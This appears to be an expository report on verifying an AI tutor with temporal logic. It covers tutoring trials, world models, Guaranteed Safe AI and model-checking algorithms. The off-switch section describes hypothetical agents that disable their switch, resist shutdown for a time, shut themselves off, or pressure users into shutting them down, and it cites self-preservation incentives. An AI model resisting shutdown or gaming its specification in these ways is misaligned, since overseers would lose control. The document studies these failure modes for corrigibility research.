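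AF able permits any amount of harm before the learner becomes able. A[¬harm U able] forbids that harm, but does not restrict harm afterward. This formula is false for the redesigned tutor because one of the two paths passes through Confused. To make it true, the developer would need hints that never confuse anybody, and the easiest way to achieve that may be to set only easy exercises. If brief confusion is acceptable, it is usually better to require AF able together with either AG EF ¬harm or AG AF ¬harm.

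### When someone can switch the agent off

Suppose the redesigned tutor gets an off switch. The model now has a step from Start to a new state, Off, which is labeled "off" and leads only to itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also models "off" as a set of absorbing states, which a system never leaves. AF able is now false, because the learner never becomes able on the path Start, Off, Off, …. Better hints would not change this. A fairness constraint could make the formula true again only by assuming that nobody uses the switch before the learner is able.

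Part of the conflict comes from how the model represents the learner. If a teacher takes over when the tutor is off, Off should have a step to a state where the learner is able without the agent, and AF able may then be true. The requirement concerns the learner's growth, which may be possible without the agent. If growth does require the agent, "every future reaches growth" and "someone can switch the agent off first" contradict each other.

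Deleting the step to Off also makes AF able true, but a developer who did this would have verified an agent that nobody can switch off. An agent that searches for plans satisfying AF able might find the same solution if it can disable the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) credits Omohundro with arguing in 2008 that most objectives give an artificial agent an incentive to preserve itself. The objective of fostering somebody's growth also creates this incentive, because a tutor can't teach while it is switched off.

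The usual fix is to weaken the formula to AF (able ∨ off), which means that the learner becomes able on every path where the agent stays on. The redesigned tutor with the switch satisfies this formula. Research on shutdown mostly describes agents by utilities or rewards rather than temporal formulas, but some of its requirements have a similar form. Among these, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise optimise for some utility function.

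The drawback of AF (able ∨ off) is that a tutor can satisfy it by switching itself off before the first exercise. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes rewards designed to produce this behavior. Every reward is negative except in the shutdown state, where it is zero, so an optimal agent moves toward shutdown.

A narrower label helps a little. The off states in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* include those where the assistant turned itself off and those where it waited and a human turned it off. A developer could use the label "stopped" only for states where a human turned the assistant off, and require AF (able ∨ stopped). A tutor that switches itself off would then fail, but one that annoys its user into turning it off would still pass.

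*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) attributes to Thornley the condition that an agent should not try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. CTL can't express this directly because it has no operators for trying or causing. The paper drops the ban on trying to cause a press, arguing that an agent might rightly encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe.

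CTL can express whether the switch works. AG EX off means that every reachable state has an off state as a possible next step, and AG (pressed ⇒ AX off) means that pressing the button always turns the agent off in the next step. If the switch works only at Start, AG EX off is false. Adding a step to Off from every other state makes it true and leaves AF (able ∨ off) true.

AX is important here because the weaker requirement AG (pressed ⇒ AF off) sets no deadline, so a tutor could satisfy it while resisting for years. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* acknowledges the same weakness in its own definition of shutdown, which allows an agent to resist temporarily, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later.

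An off switch can also break the requirement about irreparable harm. If someone switches the tutor off while the learner is confused and nobody else helps, the learner stays confused. The model then needs a second off state, labelled both "off" and "harm", that leads only to itself. Once that state is reachable, AG EF ¬harm is false. *Corrigibility Transformation* mentions a related condition from Carey and Everitt (2023), that shutdown should not cause harm. A developer could meet that condition by having a teacher take over confused learners, but would have to include the teacher in the model.

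The robot in *The Off-Switch Game* is uncertain about its estimate of what is valuable, which gives it a reason to let a human switch it off. A CTL check, by contrast, doesn't account for uncertainty about the labels. It treats "able" as true in every state people have given that label, so a proof of AF able is worth little if they labeled the wrong states.

### What "able" should mark

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) draws on positive psychology and psychotherapy to propose that machines should support people in autonomously pursuing their own growth and development. He contrasts this with systems that optimise for what people choose in the moment, such as staying longer in an app.

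Lehman built a simulation to illustrate the difference between engagement and flourishing. In it, a simple character looks for sources that meet its five needs, from shelter to self-actualisation. In one version, more attractive sources meet the need better. Another version adds highly attractive sources of belonging that satisfy the need only slowly. Lehman hypothesises that the character will spend more time on these sources and flourish less. Because he designed both the character and the sources, the simulation can show how engagement might rise while flourishing falls, but not how often this happens in real people.

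For the tutoring model, this is a reason to avoid labels such as "still uses the tutor" or "asks for another lesson". Christian, who cites Lehman, goes further and writes that true care includes empowering people "to no longer need care". The label "able" fits this well, since it means the learner can do the exercises alone. But Lehman wants to resist reducing flourishing to a single metric, and an atomic proposition reduces it to a single yes or no. The label also doesn't show whether the learner wanted this kind of growth. AF able requires growth even on paths where the learner would rather stop. If the developer lets the learner stop, then, as with the off switch, either AF able fails or stopping has to count as success.

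A developer who has settled on "can do the exercises alone" may still label finished exercises instead, because they are much easier to observe. Proving AF for that label does not prove that "able" is ever true. For example, the label "solved" is true at both Answer and Able, because the exercise is complete in both. If the tutor always does the exercise itself, the model contains only Start and Answer. AF solved is then true, since the first exercise is solved after one step, but even EF able is false, because no path leads to Able.

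A large trial in high-school mathematics found this kind of gap in practice. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes at a school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on exercises, and then they took an exam on similar problems without any help.

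The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some classes had only their books and notes. Others could use GPT Base, a ChatGPT-like interface to the language model GPT-4. The remaining classes used GPT Tutor, whose prompt contained the correct solutions, the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints rather than answers. The preprint of the trial, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

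| Condition | Practice with help | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base, compared with books only | +0.137 | −0.054 |
| GPT Tutor, compared with books only | +0.361 | −0.004 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent but lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent but had no statistically significant effect on exam scores. Anyone who labelled a state "able" based on practice scores would have preferred both AI tutors to books, although neither improved what students could do alone.

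Bastani and colleagues found it more likely that the harm came from students using GPT Base as a crutch than from its wrong answers, even though it solved the practice problems correctly only 51 per cent of the time. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", which is the step from Start to Answer in the tutoring model. Asking the students would not have revealed the problem, because those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

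Dolan (2026) points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the trial was limited to one subject at one school, measured only short-term results and took place when chatbots were still new.

Later studies do not all agree with it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports the pessimistic reading with data from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, though without an experiment. By contrast, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke found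 a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 university students. Unrestricted access worked better than access that began only after a period of independent reading.

These results count against the idea that a tutor has to restrict learners to teach them. They are easier to reconcile with the Turkish trial if what matters is how people use the AI. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and separated those who had the AI explain things from those who had it do the work. Students who had it do the work wrote essays 1.50 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. A week later, when everybody wrote without AI, they were 0.14 standard deviations behind. They made up only 9 per cent of the AI users, so the estimate rests on very few people, and the students chose how to use the AI. But Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that steered learners towards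 one way of using the same tool. In four of them, encouraging learners to work with the AI rather than delegate to it raised later test scores.

Even unaided success can be the wrong thing to label, as the Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues shows. A randomly chosen half of the students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before they could move on. For students without the AI tutor, this rule raised the share who reached three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but by itself it had no detectable effect on a test one week later. Some students may have reached the threshold through repeated exposure or lucky guesses. A developer could easily build such a rule into a tutor, label the resulting state "able" and prove AF able, because nobody gets past the exercise without meeting the condition. The proof would be correct even if the learners were no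 better off a week later.

Students who had both AI help and the rule scored about three percentage points higher on the delayed question about the first exercise than students who had the rule alone, but the difference was only marginally significant.

The evidence therefore favours a demanding definition of "able", in which a learner can solve new problems of the same kind, without the agent, some time after the lesson. If learners can pass such a test one week and fail it a month later, the model also needs a transition from Able back to Start, which makes AF AG able false.

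Even with a good test, someone has to choose the pass mark above which a learner counts as able. The average exam score in the Turkish trial was below 0.33 in every condition, so the average student in each group would fail with a pass mark of one half but pass with a mark of one quarter, even in the group that GPT Base had set back. Trials also report averages, whereas AF able is a claim about every path. An average gain of 0.28 standard deviations is compatible with many learners gaining nothing, and one such learner is enough to make AF able false.

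The word "foster" also implies that the learner grows because of the agent, which no label can capture. AF able is true whatever the cause of the growth. GPT Tutor's students did about as well on the exam as students who had only books, so any of them who ended up able might have done so without it. To test whether an agent fosters growth, a developer needs a second model of the learner without the agent. If AF able is true in both models, the learner becomes able either way, so the formula's truth is no reason to credit the agent.

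## Building the model that the formula is checked against

A model checker's verdict applies to the model, and the verdicts on the tutor have so far depended on which steps its model included. Adding one step at Confused made AG AF ¬harm false, and adding an off switch made AF able false. Anyone who reports a proof about a real agent therefore also has to justify what the model contains, which details it omits and what its branches represent.

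### What belongs inside

The smallest useful model contains only the agent's program. This is enough to check the rule that the tutor gives a hint after at most two answers in a row, because the rule concerns only what the program sends. The model only has to count answers, and the proof holds for every learner because no learner can change the count. A larger model adds the agent's tools, such as the service that delivers its messages. It treats "hint sent" and "hint delivered" as separate facts, because a tutor that always sends a hint may still fail to deliver one.

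Neither model can express the two requirements, because "harm" and "able" describe the learner. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that without a model of the world, a developer can verify how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs, but not what effects those outputs have. The model therefore has to include at least everything that can change whether a label in the formula is true. If classmates can mock a confused learner until she gives up, the model has to include classmates, because otherwise the formula is checked as though this could never happen.

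*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) shows how much a narrow model can leave out. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck to verify the onboard software of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out failures caused by software bugs, but it did not cover the physical landing or even a defective transistor in the computer that ran the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk unchanged.

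Each yes-or-no fact added to widen the model can double the number of states, and assumptions about people are much harder to check than assumptions about code. It often makes sense to build two models and report a firm result about what the program does and a weaker one about what happens to the learner.

### Which details to drop

The five-state model drops almost everything about tutoring, including the subject, the wording of the hints and the time they take. Dropping a detail merges all the situations that differ only in that detail. The state Hint, for example, stands for every hint the agent could give, good or bad.

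Merging situations into one state is safe if they have the same labels and the same possible futures. Situations that differ only in the colour of the tutor's screen probably meet this condition. Situations that differ in the learner's morale don't, because a discouraged learner may never reach Able. Including morale in the model would require at least two Start states and evidence about when learners move between them. Some mergers that don't meet the condition are still safe for certain formulas, but which ones depends on what the branches mean.

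### What a branch stands for

CTL treats all branches alike, whether they represent a choice by the tutor, as at Start, a reaction by the learner, as at Hint, or something the modeller doesn't know. For example, a developer who doesn't know whether an explanation can fail may draw one step for success and another for failure, although only one of them may exist in reality.

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) separates a system's choices from its environment's. Its logic, ATL, can also express that some of the participants can guarantee a property whatever the others do. It replaces A and E with a quantifier that names these participants. The formula ⟨⟨tutor⟩⟩F able means that the tutor has a strategy that leads to "able" however everybody else behaves. A strategy is a rule for choosing each step from what has happened so far.

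To use ATL, the developer has to say who decides at each branch. Suppose the tutor decides at Start and the learner at Hint.

| Formula | Who has to bring it about | At Start |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩F able, the same as AF able | nobody: it happens whatever anyone does | false |
| ⟨⟨tutor⟩⟩F able | the tutor alone | false |
| ⟨⟨learner⟩⟩F able | the learner alone | false |
| ⟨⟨tutor, learner⟩⟩F able, the same as EF able | the two together | true |

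Neither the tutor nor the learner can force "able" alone, because the learner may respond to every hint with confusion and the tutor may only ever give answers. Together they can force it, with a hint from the tutor and the right response from the learner. The tutor can prevent harm by itself. The formula ⟨⟨tutor⟩⟩G ¬harm is true at Start because a tutor that does every exercise never confuses the learner. This shows only that a harmless strategy exists. To find out whether the deployed tutor follows one, a developer has to put that tutor's actual choices into the model and check AG ¬harm.

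ATL also makes "repair stays possible" more precise. In the lingering variant, a confused learner may stay confused or return to Start, so AG EF ¬harm is true. If the tutor decides which of these happens, for instance by restarting the exercise, then AG ⟨⟨tutor⟩⟩F ¬harm is also true. If the learner decides, the second formula is false, even though the states and steps are the same. Alur and colleagues give an example from the Gigamax multiprocessor, in which no processor should ever permanently lose access to a memory cell. Engineers had written the requirement in CTL as AG (EF read ∧ EF write), which is true even if a processor can get access only when all the others cooperate. Alur and colleagues call the stronger ATL version "adversarial possibility" and the CTL version "collaborative possibility", which is all a learner has if it depends on others' help.

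Assigning a branch to a participant is a claim about who controls that outcome in the world. A learner can't simply decide to understand a hint, so the last row of the table overstates what the tutor and learner can guarantee together. The developer could instead assign the branch at Hint to chance, treated as a third participant. Then the tutor and learner together can't force "able" either, because the hint may fail however hard they both try.

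Checking an ATL formula takes little more time than checking a CTL formula. For models without fairness constraints, the time grows in proportion to the size of the model. But this assumes that every participant can see the current state, and a real tutor often can't tell whether a learner is confused. Alur and colleagues show that if participants have only partial information, no algorithm can decide every case.

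### Adding steps to be on the safe side

A modeller who doesn't know whether something can happen may include it anyway. Doing this consistently produces an over-approximation, a simplified model that contains every behaviour of the real system and possibly others. Many textbook guarantees about simplified models require the model to be an over-approximation, but these guarantees cover only some CTL formulas.

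Let h(s) be the state of the simplified model that stands for state s of the real system. The simplified model is an over-approximation if it meets two conditions:

- s and h(s) agree on every atomic proposition in the formula;
- if the real system can step from s to t, the simplified model can step from h(s) to h(t).

The second condition applies in one direction only, so the simplified model may have steps that the real system lacks. The usual way to meet both conditions is to merge states with the same labels and draw a step from one merged state to another whenever any member of the first had a step to any member of the second.

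Now take a formula φ that contains no temporal operators except AX, AF, AG and A[… U …], and in which "not" stands only directly in front of atomic propositions. If φ holds at h(s) in the simplified model, then φ holds at s in the real system. The proof starts with the smallest parts of the formula and works outwards:

1. For an atomic proposition or its negation, the claim is true because s and h(s) agree on it.
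2. If the claim is true for two formulas, it is true for their combinations with "and" and "or".
3. For AG φ, suppose the claim is true for φ, and AG φ holds at h(s). Take any real path s₀, s₁, s₂, … from s. By the second condition, h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), … is a path in the simplified model, so φ holds at each h(sᵢ). By the claim for φ, it also holds at each sᵢ. This is true of every real path from s, so AG φ holds at s.
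4. The same argument works for AX, AF and A[… U …], because every real path has a counterpart in the simplified model.

The argument does not work for E. If EF φ holds at h(s), the simplified model has a path to a state where φ holds, but that path may use a step that the real system does not have. For the same reason, "not" may appear only in front of atomic propositions. The formula AG ¬(AG harm) appears to contain only A operators, but ¬AG harm is equivalent to EF ¬harm, which uses E.

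The lecture slides *Model Checking, Abstractions and Reductions* (2022) describe AG EF reset, "the system can always be reset", as universal safety combined with existential liveness. AG EF ¬harm has the same form, and because its EF part is existential, it can hold on an over-approximation of the system but fail on the system itself.

### An invented repair

Suppose the real system is the Quit variant, in which some confused learners give up for good. A developer who sees no need for two harmful states merges Confused and Quit into a single state called Upset.

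```
Real system:   Hint → Confused → Start
                      Confused → Quit → Quit → …

Simplified:    Hint → Upset → Start
                      Upset → Upset
```

The merged model meets both conditions. Confused and Quit are both labelled "harm", and every real step has a counterpart. The step from Upset to Start comes from Confused, and the step from Upset to itself comes from the steps from Confused to Quit and from Quit to Quit. AG EF ¬harm is true in the merged model because Upset can always step to Start. It is false in the real system because Quit can only step to itself. By merging the two states, the developer gave Quit a step to Start that only Confused should have.

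AG AF ¬harm does not have this problem. It is false in both the simplified model, which has a path that stays in Upset forever, and the real system. The formulas from the earlier sections divide as follows.

| Formula | If true in an over-approximation, must it be true in the real system? |
|---|---|
| AG ¬harm | yes |
| AG AF ¬harm | yes |
| AF able | yes |
| AG (pressed ⇒ AX off) | yes |
| AG EF ¬harm | no |
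| AG EF able | no |
| AG EX off | no |

If a developer merges a state where the off switch works with one where it is broken, AG EX off may be true in the merged model, and the developer may wrongly conclude that someone can always switch the agent off. AG (pressed ⇒ AX off) doesn't carry this risk. Because it contains no E, if it is true in the merged model, it is also true in the original.

For the formulas marked "yes", the guarantee applies only when the formula is true of the model with merged states. For example, AF able is true of the redesigned tutor, but it becomes false if a developer merges Start and Hint, because the step between them becomes a loop that a path can follow forever. A false alarm like this takes up time, but it doesn't make a dangerous agent look safe.

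For AG EF ¬harm, neither a true nor a false result is reliable. For example, a cautious developer may include Quit in case some learners give up. If no learner ever does, the formula is false in the model but true in reality.

The developer can try to prove a stronger formula that contains only A operators. If AG AF ¬harm is true in the over-approximation, it is true in the real system, and so is AG EF ¬harm. If the stronger formula fails, the developer can keep two sets of steps. The checker uses the first set, which contains every step that may happen, for the A operators. It uses the second set for the E operators. This set contains a step from one merged state to another only if every real state in the first can step to a real state in the second. It has no step from Upset to Start, because Quit, one of the real states merged into Upset, can't take that step. A checker that uses both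 sets therefore no longer reports that repair is always possible.

Even then, the checker may be unable to prove a requirement that the system satisfies. *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004) shows that the frameworks of the time were inherently incomplete for properties with existential parts. Its solution is to let the checker "focus" a merged state, replacing it with a set of more precise ones. In the tutoring example, that would mean separating Confused from Quit again.

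The comparison so far is between two transition systems. For a program, a computer can guarantee the two conditions. *Model Checking and Abstraction*, by Clarke, Grumberg and Long, describes a method that constructs a program's simplified model without examining the full one, and demonstrates it on examples that include a processor circuit. Nobody has a program text for a learner, so the developer writes the simplified model directly. Finding out whether real learners have steps that the model lacks takes evidence about those learners, because a proof about the model can't settle it.

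### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs about models of the world. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI, since even a superintelligent system can't do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check, however hard they are to find, and the paper mentions a checker for general mathematics written in 300 lines of Python. In their plan, AI systems write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications, and secure hardware runs only programs that come with such a proof.

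A proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. The plan therefore also relies on the claim that people can precisely model the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems" as formal systems. This is plausible for some of the plan's examples. A specification that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials is easy to write, and it concerns a system that engineers designed. The claim is much less plausible for an AI that designs only molecules that are provably safe for humans.

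Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, turned the idea into a general framework called Guaranteed Safe AI. In this framework, a world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. In a CTL check, these components are the transition system, the formula and the model checker, but the framework also allows probabilities and bounds on the risk of failure. It requires the world model to cover all relevant future effects of the AI and its environment, and to over-approximate them if feasible.

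The framework ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain the assumptions implicitly |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
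| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels, such as a strong model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people it deals with. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing things a person might do and requiring the verifier to check the specification for each, rather than predicting what the person will do.

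The branch at Hint is a small example of this. If a tutor avoids harm whatever the learner does, the developer can prove it harmless without relying on psychology. But including every way a learner might behave makes it nearly impossible to prove that the tutor eventually fosters growth, because the model then includes a learner who never understands, and AF able is false. The developer has to exclude that learner by assumption, as the learner constraint did.

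### Can anyone model people and the physical world?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. He argues that a guarantee about whether a DNA sequence can cause harm would require simulating a virus in a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A simulation of the body would also need data about its starting state, and by 2024 Google researchers had mapped about a millionth of a human brain after several years of work. Dickson adds that for a chatbot that might spread misinformation, it isn't even clear whose mind the model should include. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that modelling biology this well would take something like a thousand years of progress.

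Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model only has to be sound. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact value, and it doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions. Similarly, she argues that we could guarantee that a virus won't infect a human body without simulating the body, by checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pairing lets the virus in. She concedes that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies and is too hard for current methods.

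This answers the demand for exact simulation, but not the whole objection. Dickson had pointed out that a sequence can also do harm if somebody uses gene-editing tools to insert it into human cells, and the surface-protein test does not cover that. The test over-approximates one route to harm, and people still have to know all the routes. In a comment below Ammann's reply, Omohundro narrows the claim further. A biosafety board would write a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the synthesis machine keeps to it. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed to determine automatically which sequences are safe. A proof about the machine is much more credible, because the machine is a designed system. The board's judgement about each sequence has the same role as people's labels in the tutoring model.

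Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include the chance that it is wrong. If that chance is at most ε in each step, a proof about n steps should give a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the requirement holds in reality. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000. AG and AF have no last step, so the bound falls to zero over an endless future, which makes this answer more useful for requirements with a deadline.

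Their second answer is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must live in a world that is predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee has to cover every course of events that could end badly, while the AI needs to foresee only one for its plan to work. The third is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Other people can then inspect and dispute the assumptions, which is a real advantage over testing. But explicit assumptions can still be false, and the case for "guarantees" depends on their being true. Martinez Suñe objects that Dickson misreads the proposal as aiming for a zero failure rate, because the specification may itself allow a small probability of harm. But calculating that probability also requires a model.

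Ammann also relies on monitoring. While the agent runs, a program compares what happens with the world model and hands over to a more cautious controller if the two disagree. In one design, the developer verifies that the advanced controller never leaves the states from which this backup can recover, which requires looking only about two steps ahead. In ATL terms this is AG ⟨⟨backup⟩⟩F safe, which is stronger than AG EF safe because the backup itself must be able to bring the system to safety. A monitor can detect that the real system has taken a step missing from the model, although the step may already have done damage. But if the model includes a way out of Quit that the real system lacks, the monitor can't detect the error, because no observed step ever contradicts the model.

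Another commenter, who had declined to become a co-author of the 2024 paper, denies that useful over-approximations are feasible and calls the agenda "vaporware". Others reply that the research has only just begun. A model that assumes people might do anything is a sound over-approximation and easy to build, but hardly any requirement can be proved on it. One reader asks for an over-approximation of human psychology. Another suggests assuming that messages shorter than some number of bits can't manipulate people, but admits that nobody knows the number.

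Both sides accept some limits. Dickson expects verification to keep improving software in cars and power plants. Ammann thinks the approach is best suited to fields with solid science, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and poorly suited to chatbots or to problems that depend on what individual people do. By her criterion, the tutor's program is a good candidate for a proof, but its learner is not.

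### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the budget as £59 million. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", which it described as an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Teams were to demonstrate it in physical settings as well as in software.

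The plan has changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, attributed the change to the speed of progress in frontier AI. ARIA cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems and moved its £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof. It also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the first priority. Existing projects continue to their scheduled end. In one of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals and then built mathematical models of the processes.

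Ammann has since become director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, states that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to strengthen society's defences with verified software and hardware, and to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them.

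ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and the urgency of cybersecurity, not to the difficulty of modelling the world. But the change does move the first demonstrations to the area where the world-model objection is weakest, because a program's text largely determines what the program does. In an earlier American military research programme, teams of attackers tested systems, including a helicopter, that had verified components, and those components withstood the attacks.

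The programme offers less so far for requirements about people. The revised thesis lists better ways to elicit and audit specifications among its open problems. Ammann writes that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine with particular care. Her programme is developing tools to help them, for example by finding hidden assumptions and surprising consequences. Such a tool might show that a model of the tutor lets learners return from Quit, but somebody would then have to find out whether learners actually do.

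## Running the model checker and reading its answer

Once the developer has a formula and a model, the check is automatic. A CTL model checker works from the innermost part of the formula outwards and computes the set of states where each part is true, so it doesn't have to go through the paths one by one. The system satisfies the formula if its initial state is in the set for the whole formula.

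### Growing and shrinking sets of states

For a set Z of states, let EX Z be the set of states with at least one next state in Z, and AX Z the set of states whose next states are all in Z. Let p also stand for the set of states where p holds. Then three of the temporal operators are solutions of equations:

```
EF p  =  the smallest Z with  Z = p ∪ EX Z
AF p  =  the smallest Z with  Z = p ∪ AX Z
AG p  =  the largest  Z with  Z = p ∩ AX Z
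```

The sign ∪ joins two sets, and ∩ keeps only the elements they share. The first equation means that a state can reach p if p already holds there or if one of its next states can reach p. A solution of such an equation is called a fixed point because putting it into the right-hand side gives the same set. *Efficient Generation of Counterexamples and Witnesses in Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 1995) gives the equations for E[φ U ψ] and EG φ, and the three equations above follow from those two by the equivalences between the operators.

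To find the smallest solution, the checker starts with the empty set and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the set stops growing. To find the largest, it starts with the set of all states and does the same until the set stops shrinking. Every round except the last adds or removes at least one state, so the process always ends on a finite model.

In the tutoring model, the rounds for AF able and EF able are as follows.

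| Round | AF able | EF able |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Able | Able |
| 2 | Able (stable) | Able, Hint |
| 3 | | Able, Hint, Start |
| 4 | | all five states |
| 5 | | all five states (stable) |

For AF able, the checker adds a state only if all its next states are already in the set. The set starts with Able and never grows, because Hint, the only other state with a step to Able, also has a step to Confused. For EF able, one next state in the set is enough, so the checker adds Hint in the second round, Start in the third, and Answer and Confused in the fourth.

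To check AG EF ¬harm, the model checker first finds the states that satisfy the inner formula, EF ¬harm. It starts with the four harmless states and adds Confused in the next round, because Confused can step to Start. It then computes AG, which keeps all five states because no step leads out of the full set, so the whole formula is true in every state.

In the Quit variant, where a confused learner may give up for good, the set does shrink. EF ¬harm holds in every state except Quit. The AG computation removes Confused, because Confused can step to Quit, and then Hint, because Hint can step to Confused. It then removes Start and finally Answer. Only Able remains, so AG EF ¬harm is false at Start.

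The words "smallest" and "largest" matter because the equations have other solutions. The set of all five states also solves the equation for AF able, but the reasoning is circular. Start belongs because Hint and Answer do, and Answer belongs because Start does, even though a path can alternate between Start and Answer forever without reaching Able. The smallest solution contains only states from which every path reaches Able in a limited number of steps. The equation for AG p needs the largest solution because the empty set always solves it.

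In practice the developer writes the model in a checker's input language and leaves the rounds to the program. For nuXmv, a widely used checker, the tutoring model looks like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR
  state : {Start, Hint, Answer, Confused, Able};
ASSIGN
  init(state) := Start;
  next(state) := case
    state = Start    : {Hint, Answer};
    state = Hint     : {Able, Confused};
    state = Answer   : Start;
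    state = Confused : Start;
    TRUE             : Able;
  esac;
DEFINE
  harm := state = Confused;
  able := state = Able;
CTLSPEC AG EF !harm
CTLSPEC AF able
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The first formula is true and the second is false, as in the calculation by hand.

### What the check costs

The algorithm that Clarke and colleagues published in 1986 runs in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model (the number of states plus the number of steps). For EF p, for example, it works backwards from the states where p holds and follows each step only once, instead of going over the whole model in every round. The tutoring model has five states and seven steps, and AG EF ¬harm has length four (AG, EF, ¬ and harm), so checking it takes about 4 × 12 = 48 small operations.

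Formulas are usually short, so the checking time depends almost entirely on the model. Suppose the developer wants to track ten skills and records for each whether the agent has explained it, whether the learner has practised it and whether the learner has mastered it. That makes 30 yes-or-no variables and 2³⁰ possible states, about 1.07 billion. A checker that handled a million states per second would need 18 minutes to look at each state once. With twenty skills there are 60 variables, and the same checker would need more than 36,000 years. This growth is called the state explosion problem. A checker can skip states that the system can't reach, such as those where a learner has mastered a skill before anyone has explained it, but each independent variable still doubles the number of states.

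In 1986, Clarke and colleagues thought their method useful for up to a few thousand states. Symbolic model checkers such as nuXmv can handle many more because they represent a set of states by a logical formula that is true of exactly those states, instead of listing them. With 30 variables, there may be more than 500 million harmless states, but the formula ¬harm describes them all with a single variable. A formula also represents the model's steps, using one copy of the variables for the present state and another for the next.

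The checker stores these formulas as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions. For a fixed order of the questions, two formulas that describe the same set have the same diagram, so the checker can easily detect when a set has stopped changing. By the early 1990s, researchers had used refinements of this method on systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. But its success depends on regularity in the model, and for some systems the diagrams become too large to store. Large industrial designs remain difficult, and merging states is still often necessary, despite its risks for formulas like AG EF ¬harm.

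### When the answer is "false"

A checker that reports "false" usually also returns a counterexample. The form of the counterexample depends on the formula.

| Failed formula | Model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AG ¬harm | original | a finite path: Start, Hint, Confused |
| AF able | original | a path that ends in a loop: Start, Answer, Start, Answer, … |
| AG AF ¬harm | lingering variant | a path to a loop: Start, Hint, Confused, Confused, … |
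| AG EF ¬harm | Quit variant | a path to Quit, together with everything that can follow from there |

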